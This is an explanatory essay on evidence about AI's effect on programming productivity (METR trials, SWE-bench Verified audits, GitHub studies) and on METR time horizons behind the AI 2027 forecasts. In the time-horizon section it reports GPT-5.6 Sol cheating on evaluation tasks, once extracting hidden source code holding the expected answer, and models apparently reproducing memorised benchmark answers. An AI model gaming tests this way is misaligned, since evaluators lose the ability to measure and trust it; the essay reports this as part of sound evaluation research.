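Anthropic sells Claude Code, so a forecast that AI will soon write all code is good advertising. When the company published its figure of more than 80 percent, it was preparing to go public and was valued at almost $1 trillion, according to Fortune. The figure could therefore appeal to investors as well as customers.

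That is a reason to want outside evidence, but it doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. He works among some of the heaviest users of the newest tools and could honestly overestimate how quickly everyone else will follow. Commercial interest doesn't predict the figures very well either, since Microsoft also sells a coding assistant and its chief executive claimed only 30 percent. In the June post, Anthropic also cautioned that its most impressive number, an eightfold increase in the code its typical engineer merged per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

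Outsiders also can't check the share. It depends on how a company classifies a line that Claude drafted and an engineer then rewrote, and on whether it counts throwaway tools the same way as the product.

### What a share of code can hide

Even an accurate share would show little about productivity, because AI can add code that nobody would otherwise have written. If the amount people write by hand stays the same and AI comes to write a share *s* of the total, the total grows by a factor of

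1 / (1 − *s*).

AI could reach Amodei's 90 percent without replacing any human work if people kept writing as much code as before and the total grew tenfold. At the other extreme, the total could stay the same while people wrote a tenth as much as before.

Anthropic's numbers are compatible with a large amount of extra code. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80 percent of it, people write 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times as much as they did then. If Claude's share were 87.5 percent, they would write the same amount as in 2024. The true share may be higher still, since several engineers say they have stopped writing code by hand. Some of the extra work was clearly useful, such as more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them.

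At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI mostly replaced handwritten code. Developers went from making about 21 code changes a month to 44. If AI wrote 90 percent of the 44, developers wrote about four a month by hand, a fifth of what they had written before.

### A trial that randomized tasks

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, directly measured AI's effect on working time. In Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. They worked on well-known open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had contributed to them for five years on average.

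Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. AI was allowed on 136 tasks and not on the other 110. When allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none, and most used a code editor called Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, logged their own working time and received $150 an hour.

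Fixing the list of tasks in advance matters because AI can inflate other measures of output. A developer using AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into three, but neither would help them finish a listed task sooner.

The outcome was the percentage change in average completion time when AI was allowed. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict this change, and paid them more for accurate answers. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

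| Source of the figure | Change in completion time | One-hour task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% shorter | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 71 minutes |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent. Its lower end is close to no effect, so the trial is much better evidence that the forecasts were wrong than that the slowdown was large. The raw times differed by 34 percent, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 19 percent.

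Both groups of experts got the direction wrong, and their errors were almost the same size. Knowing how AI models work did not help the machine-learning experts predict how useful the models would be to people who already knew their code very well. The experts gave single numbers, so the trial can't show whether their ranges would have been too narrow.

### Why the developers thought they were faster

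The developers' error is harder to excuse than the experts', because they had done the work. After weeks of using AI, they still believed it had saved them a fifth of their time, although the hours they had logged contradicted this. Yet their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one.

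To judge how much time AI saves on a task, a developer has to guess how long the task would have taken without it. He may judge by effort instead, and some participants said that working with AI took less effort. Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They may notice time spent waiting less than time spent typing. This explanation is plausible, but Becker and colleagues found the evidence unclear on whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

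The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when they would have been quicker without it. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, and AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that contributors had built up over years. The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code they kept.

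Several of these causes would be weaker or absent on a new project or in unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing to such work. Sixteen people is also a small sample, even if each completes many tasks. Only 44 percent had used Cursor before, though those who had were slowed about as much as the rest.

METR's trial does give a reason to discount other people's estimates of their own speed. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI, but developers believed they took 0.80 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would have without AI. The company said the real figure was probably somewhat lower. If its staff overestimated by the same factor as the developers in the trial,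 the real figure would be about 2.7 times. Their error could easily be larger or smaller, since their tools and work were different.

### The follow-up and the people who refused to give up AI

The 19 percent slowdown reported in 2025 was for programmers using AI models from early that year. The length of tasks that AI can complete has grown many times over since then, so it is a mistake to cite the figure as the effect of current tools.

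METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, and the returning developers' interval overlaps slightly with that of the first trial, so these results alone don't prove that AI had become more helpful.

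METR thinks it probably had, and that its new estimates are too low. The experiment required people to do half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused to take part on those terms. Of those who did join, between 30 and 50 percent said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another said "my head's going to explode" if he did too much of his work by hand.

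Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. With AI, all ten take eight hours, a saving of 20 percent. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up from the experiment, the remaining seven take six and a half hours instead of seven, and the measured saving is only 7 percent, even though every reported time is accurate.

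The refusals don't prove that the benefit is large, because the developers of early 2025 were also keen on AI while it was slowing them down. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept tasks they disliked. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement and is redesigning the study. One option is to assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks but might discourage even more of them from joining.

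### SWE-bench Verified

During the first trial, which found a slowdown, AI systems were quickly getting better at similar work on a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after expert software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older set and removed faulty ones. The AI receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change. It solves the problem if the change makes a set of hidden tests pass without breaking anything that worked before.

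The best score was 55 percent when AI Digest opened its survey in late 2024, and 80.9 percent at the end of 2025. But a project wouldn't always accept a change that passes the tests. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that AI agents working alone on the trial's projects could often get the core of a task right, but left out documentation, broke style rules or didn't write tests. A developer who has to fix these problems may save little time. This is one way that a high score and a slowdown can both be accurate.

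In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. By then the record had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the slow progress was due to the models or to faults in the problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of those problems.

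In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1 percent of the problems had other faults.

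About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, are faulty. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent, and a record of 80.9 percent would be close to that maximum. A forecaster who took the slow rise in scores in late 2025 as a sign that AI was reaching its limits would have been misled by the test's faulty problems.

However, models solved some of these problems, apparently because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a setting that the description didn't require and that the project had added in a later version. OpenAI also got leading models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce solutions or details of problems from memory. Nobody knows whether leaked answers raised the scores more than faulty tests lowered them.

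OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

### From code to finished software

Two studies from 2026 measured developers' output in their ordinary work, with newer tools than those in METR's first trial. One of them, by He and colleagues, studied a company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The chief counted output in merged pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

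Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12 percent when developers first adopted AI, and most of the gain came later as they used it more. A short experiment might therefore miss much of the benefit, though some of the later gain may arise because productive developers use AI more.

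The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt. Estimates of the average gain range from 14 to 42 percent depending on the statistical method, and at the low end the gain is not clearly different from zero. The gain was 44 percent in projects started since 2022, but only a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. METR also found evidence in its first trial that the size and maturity of the projects contributed to the slowdown. In its follow-up, however, the estimated time saving was smaller for the new developers, even though their projects included smaller and less mature ones.

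The researchers found little sign that engineers were gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company had trouble checking so much code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from 19 to 84 percent. Engineers didn't have to undo changes more often, which is mildly reassuring, although that measure would miss bugs that take months to appear. The researchers consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry, because this company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

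*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, including agents that work on their own, each measure of output rose by the following factor.

| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
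| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

AI's effect on programming looks transformative if measured by lines of code, but useful and ordinary if measured by releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of their model where the two start out equally important, doubling the supply of code while human effort stays fixed raises output at the next stage by 21 percent, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26 percent.

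More releases may not benefit users. The researchers also tracked four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study can't show which, and it excludes software that companies build for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

The measures disagree mostly because they count different things, and several also cover different tools and developers.

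| Measure | What it counts | Result | Conclusion it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company shares of code | Code that a company attributes to AI | More than 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | That engineers are five times as productive, or that other firms have similar shares |
| Detection on GitHub | Python functions that appear to be AI-generated | 29% in the United States | That AI writes the same share of private code, or of code in late 2026 |
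| METR's 2025 trial | Time that experienced developers need for tasks in familiar projects | 19% longer with AI | That current tools slow developers down |
| METR's follow-up | The same, for tasks that people were willing to do without AI | 18% shorter for returning developers, 4% for new ones | That AI saves little time for those who rely on it most |
| SWE-bench Verified | Known problems that AI solves according to hidden tests | 80.9% at the end of 2025 | That AI can do four-fifths of a programmer's job, or that the other fifth is beyond it |
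| Pull requests at one company | Bundles of code changes per developer | 2.09 times as many, of which AI explains a factor of about 1.46 | That a typical company would gain as much, or that its product improved as much |
| Commits and releases on GitHub | Output at successive stages of production | 180% more commits, 30% more releases | That users benefit in proportion, or that companies' internal software shows the same pattern |

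## The length of tasks AI can complete, and the AI 2027 forecast

METR (2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an even chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person 12 hours. For GPT-4, released three years earlier, the estimate is less than four minutes.

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relied partly on an earlier version of this trend. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes far more intelligent than people by the end of that year. Its authors later moved their own estimates to around 2029, then back to 2027 in November 2026.

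### How METR computes a time horizon

The method is to time people on a set of tasks, run the AI on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

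"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" bases the length of each task on how long it took hired professionals with about five years' experience. The length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For 21 tasks there were no human times, so the paper uses researchers' estimates.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues assumed that a model's chance of success on a task of length *t* is

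*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))),

and a statistical program found the values of *h* and *β* that best matched the results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50 percent, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The other number, *β*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 80 percent gives

80 percent horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

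For Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours and *β* is about 0.6, so its 80 percent horizon is roughly a tenth as long, or 70 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI can work alone. AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its 50 percent horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 percent horizon therefore doesn't mean that each attempt has an even chance of success.

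### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows of the table come from that update.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
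| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours | Depends on how cheating is scored |

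In March 2026 METR fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, so the values for late 2025 are slightly too high. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were hard enough to show the limit of its ability. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

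The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how cheating is counted. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested with the same software, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. Depending on which figure they quoted, someone could claim that AI had made no progress since February or that the horizon had grown more than 20-fold.

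The three figures appear to be the latest horizons METR has published, but METR considers none of them robust. Other evidence led it to believe that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd has since estimated that the best models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal capability index, so it is not a new measurement.

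### Why the horizons are so uncertain

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30. METR had measured human times for just five of those 31. The earlier set also had few tasks at the lengths that mattered in 2025, with only 14 of one to four hours, as *how to game the metr plot* points out.

With so few tasks, reasonable choices about the analysis can change the result a lot. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. The model had done very well on a few public machine learning problems, which Anthropic said it had not trained on. The task lengths are also imprecise. Most researcher estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and correcting for these errors might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent.

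Because of how the curve is fitted, a model that succeeds at more tasks can get a shorter 50 percent horizon. In one check, METR counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the curve flatter, so it drops to 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80 percent horizon.

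The human times also come from people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. If that ratio applied generally, someone who knew the code would finish a 12-hour task in 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. Horizons also vary by kind of task. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen.

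Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so artificial, and the group of people timed so small and unrepresentative, that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 percent success rate does not measure reliability, and he considers unreliability the main weakness of these systems.

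These are good reasons not to take a 12-hour horizon literally, but they give less reason to doubt the trend. If every task takes a tenth of the stated time, every horizon is ten times too long and the doubling time is unchanged. Requiring more reliability also has little effect on the growth rate. In the original paper, the 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50 percent horizon every 207. But an error that grew with the length of the task would distort the trend, and METR has mostly estimated how long the longest tasks take instead of timing them.

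### Extending the trend from 12 hours

The doubling time depends on which models and tasks are included. In METR's January update, it was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. With the older set of tasks, it was 109 days for the period since 2024.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Reaching a one-month horizon would take 3.8 doublings (log₂ 13.9), which is about 11 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or two years if it doubles every 196 days.

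| Starting point, February 2026 | Target | Doublings | Date at 89 days each | Date at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50 percent | One month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| 12 hours at 50 percent | One year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 70 minutes at 80 percent | One month | 7.2 | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| 70 minutes at 80 percent | One year | 10.8 | September 2028 | November 2031 |

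Kwa and colleagues originally extrapolated that AI would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon among the models METR tested. The best models have gained about 14 points a year, which would mean a doubling every 130 days, a rate between the two in the table.

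The starting point is also uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That is 3.7 doublings, almost as many as it takes to get from 12 hours to a month. The same tasks are hard for every model, so METR's errors tend to affect all the horizons together. METR therefore trusts the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the 80 percent horizon in April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

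The experts gave a 50 percent chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings from Mythos Preview's result. Even at the slow rate of 196 days per doubling, that would take about nine months, so the experts were in effect predicting that progress would slow sharply. The existing trend gave no reason to expect this, though they may have had other reasons.

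### No agreed length for AGI

The table gives dates for month-long and year-long horizons, but reaching either would not necessarily mean that AGI had arrived. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most projects that take people months involve working with others and changing the plan along the way. The METR author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the job entirely alone. That question has no right answer, because no task in the set involves going back and forth with a person.

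The two main forecasters behind AI 2027's dates set very different thresholds for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's programming about 30 times as fast and as cheaply. Nikola Jurkovic chose an 80 percent horizon of a month and a half, while Eli Lifland chose ten years, partly to allow for the gap between METR's tasks and real work. These thresholds are 6.3 doublings apart, which would take a year and a half if the horizon doubled every 89 days and more than three years if it doubled every 196.

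It isn't even certain that such a threshold exists. An AI that could do tasks of any length as well as people can might seem to have an infinite horizon, but it might be finite, because METR counts absolute success and people also fail more often at longer tasks. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to the full automation of coding, and whether any finite one does.

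### The AI 2027 model and its shrinking doublings

The simpler of AI 2027's two forecasting methods started with an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of about 4.5 months, then calculated when the horizon would reach each forecaster's threshold. To allow for uncertainty, it repeated the calculation many times with inputs drawn from ranges the forecasters had chosen.

The forecasters gave a roughly 40 percent chance that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. They argued that later doublings might be easier because going from one-month to two-month tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

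Suppose the first doubling takes a time *T*. The next takes 0.9*T*, the one after that 0.81*T*, and so on. The first *n* doublings take

*T*(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10*T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10*T*, so infinitely many doublings fit within ten times the length of the first. If *T* is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after April 2025, in about January 2029.

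| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Months if each takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10 percent less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | A month and a half of work | 45 | 29.3 |
| 15 | 4 years of work | 67.5 | 35.7 |
| 20 | 131 years of work | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | 134,000 years of work | 135 | 43.1 |

If each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, the choice of threshold hardly matters. The horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold (a month and a half) after 29 months and Lifland's (ten years) after 37, a gap of eight months. If every doubling took the same time, the gap would be 28 months.

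The 10 percent figure matters much more. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45. With a 15 percent reduction, it would become infinite after 30 months. The METR author notes that in a later version of the AI Futures model, changing a similar setting can move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

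The forecasters preferred a second method, which estimated when AI would saturate the machine learning benchmark RE-Bench and then added time for the remaining differences between that test and real work. Part of this method used the same growth assumptions as the first.

### The critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed critique of the model and its code. He objected that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. Lowering the starting value in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still left the most likely date for a superhuman coder in mid-2026, although it moved the median to 2035. The model gave no uncertainty range for the 10 percent figure, and he found the arguments for it weak.

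He also showed that METR's data, which had only 11 points, could support very different forecasts. He fitted two curves to the data about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

Even the "exponential" version of the AI 2027 model had accelerating growth, because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research. Applying this assumption to past years, titotal calculated that it implied research was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up was 3 to 30 percent.

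Two of the objections were about presentation. The authors had shared a graph of AI 2027's predicted horizons that did not come from the model. They had also published a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had chosen.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500. They apologized for the graph, agreed that they had not clearly explained the role of judgement in the RE-Bench dates, and dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. Lifland later said that the resulting changes might move their median significantly.

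They defended the overall approach, arguing that a forecast has to include important influences even when there is little data on them, and that nobody had published a better model. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but thought titotal's alternative was less plausible. They said that without built-in superexponential growth, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would fall but stay above 10 percent, given their other assumptions.

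Titotal was right that the model's most influential assumption had almost no data behind it. The best available model can still be inaccurate, and the simulations made the dates look better supported than they were. But using a plain exponential also means choosing a curve, and 11 data points are too few to either establish acceleration or rule it out. The critique therefore weakens the case for 2027 but doesn't show that 2027 was too early.

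Lifland had already begun revising the model when the critique appeared. The new version included a range for the 10 percent figure, allowed superexponential growth to begin later, and modeled AI's effect on research in more detail. Its two methods gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, about two years later than his earlier results. It still gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

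### The scenario's year and the authors' probabilities

AI 2027 presented 2027 as a plausible year for superintelligence to arrive, but many readers took it as a prediction that it would arrive then. When it was published, none of its authors had 2027 as their median estimate. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and others had later ones.

The most likely year in a forecast can still be unlikely. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45 percent over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is an 80 percent chance that the milestone will arrive in a year other than 2027. A scenario gives each event one date, so it can't show this spread. If the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, the scenario's date will be wrong, but the forecast behind it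 may have been well calibrated.

Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a break in relations is at least as likely as a break and an invasion together.

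This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion makes the break easier to imagine by giving a reason for it, but it is also one more thing that has to happen. If a scenario depends on five developments, each with a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Each added detail about months, companies or governments lowers the chance that the whole scenario comes true.

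But the conclusion of a story can be much more likely than the story itself. AI might automate its own development in 2027 at a different company, by a different method and with a different response from governments than the ones in AI 2027. The chance of automation in 2027 is the combined chance of all these possibilities, so an implausible detail in AI 2027 is weak evidence that its date is wrong.

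### How reality compared with the scenario

The scenario's detail did allow an early check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. A preliminary estimate using data up to July 2026 raised the figure to about 75 percent.

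The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combined them. Averaging over categories gives the 65 percent figure, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75 percent. They chose the less flattering method, which makes it harder to accuse them of favouring themselves.

In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65 percent of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 percent, the same calculation gives roughly August 2027 to late 2028. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the transition, though AI's help with research could speed it up.

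Their forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again, but the milestone changed too.

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Model medians of 2027 and 2028 for the project's two forecasters |
| June 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2029 and 2030 from Lifland's revised model |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
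| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50 percent chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 |

An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to achieve, is an AI so useful that the company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

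*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the change in April. METR's new tasks and models showed faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the second change alone would bring the date forward by about six months, and it was based on his judgement of one model rather than a measured trend.

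By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They assumed that the percentage gain in speed doubles at regular intervals, so engineers who work 50% faster with AI today would work 100% faster after one doubling and 200% faster after two. This method avoids having to decide which horizon is long enough, but it requires an accurate figure for today's gain, and engineers' own estimates may be wrong. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

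### The return to 2027

The change in November followed a new METR report. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

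METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into about a 1.7x speed-up from AI, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. This is compatible with the estimate that progress was at 75 percent of the predicted pace, because that estimate measures how far AI has come, not how much it is helping researchers now.

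The 1.7 figure is very uncertain. It is close to 2^0.8, or 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. If the total acceleration was 1.3 times rather than 2, the same calculation gives 1.2, and if it was 3 times, it gives 2.4.

The public has little way to check the report. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic could remove anything confidential and took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR treated staff polls with claimed speed-ups of up to 12 times as very weak evidence.

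Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that doesn't rule out other kinds of spending.

Naam's main objection is that AI does much worse on real work than on METR's tasks. He calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap is expected because the companies' researchers know their own code, while METR's contractors were up to 18 times slower than maintainers. Adjusting for the full factor of 18 would still leave the METR-based estimates about twice as long as Naam's.

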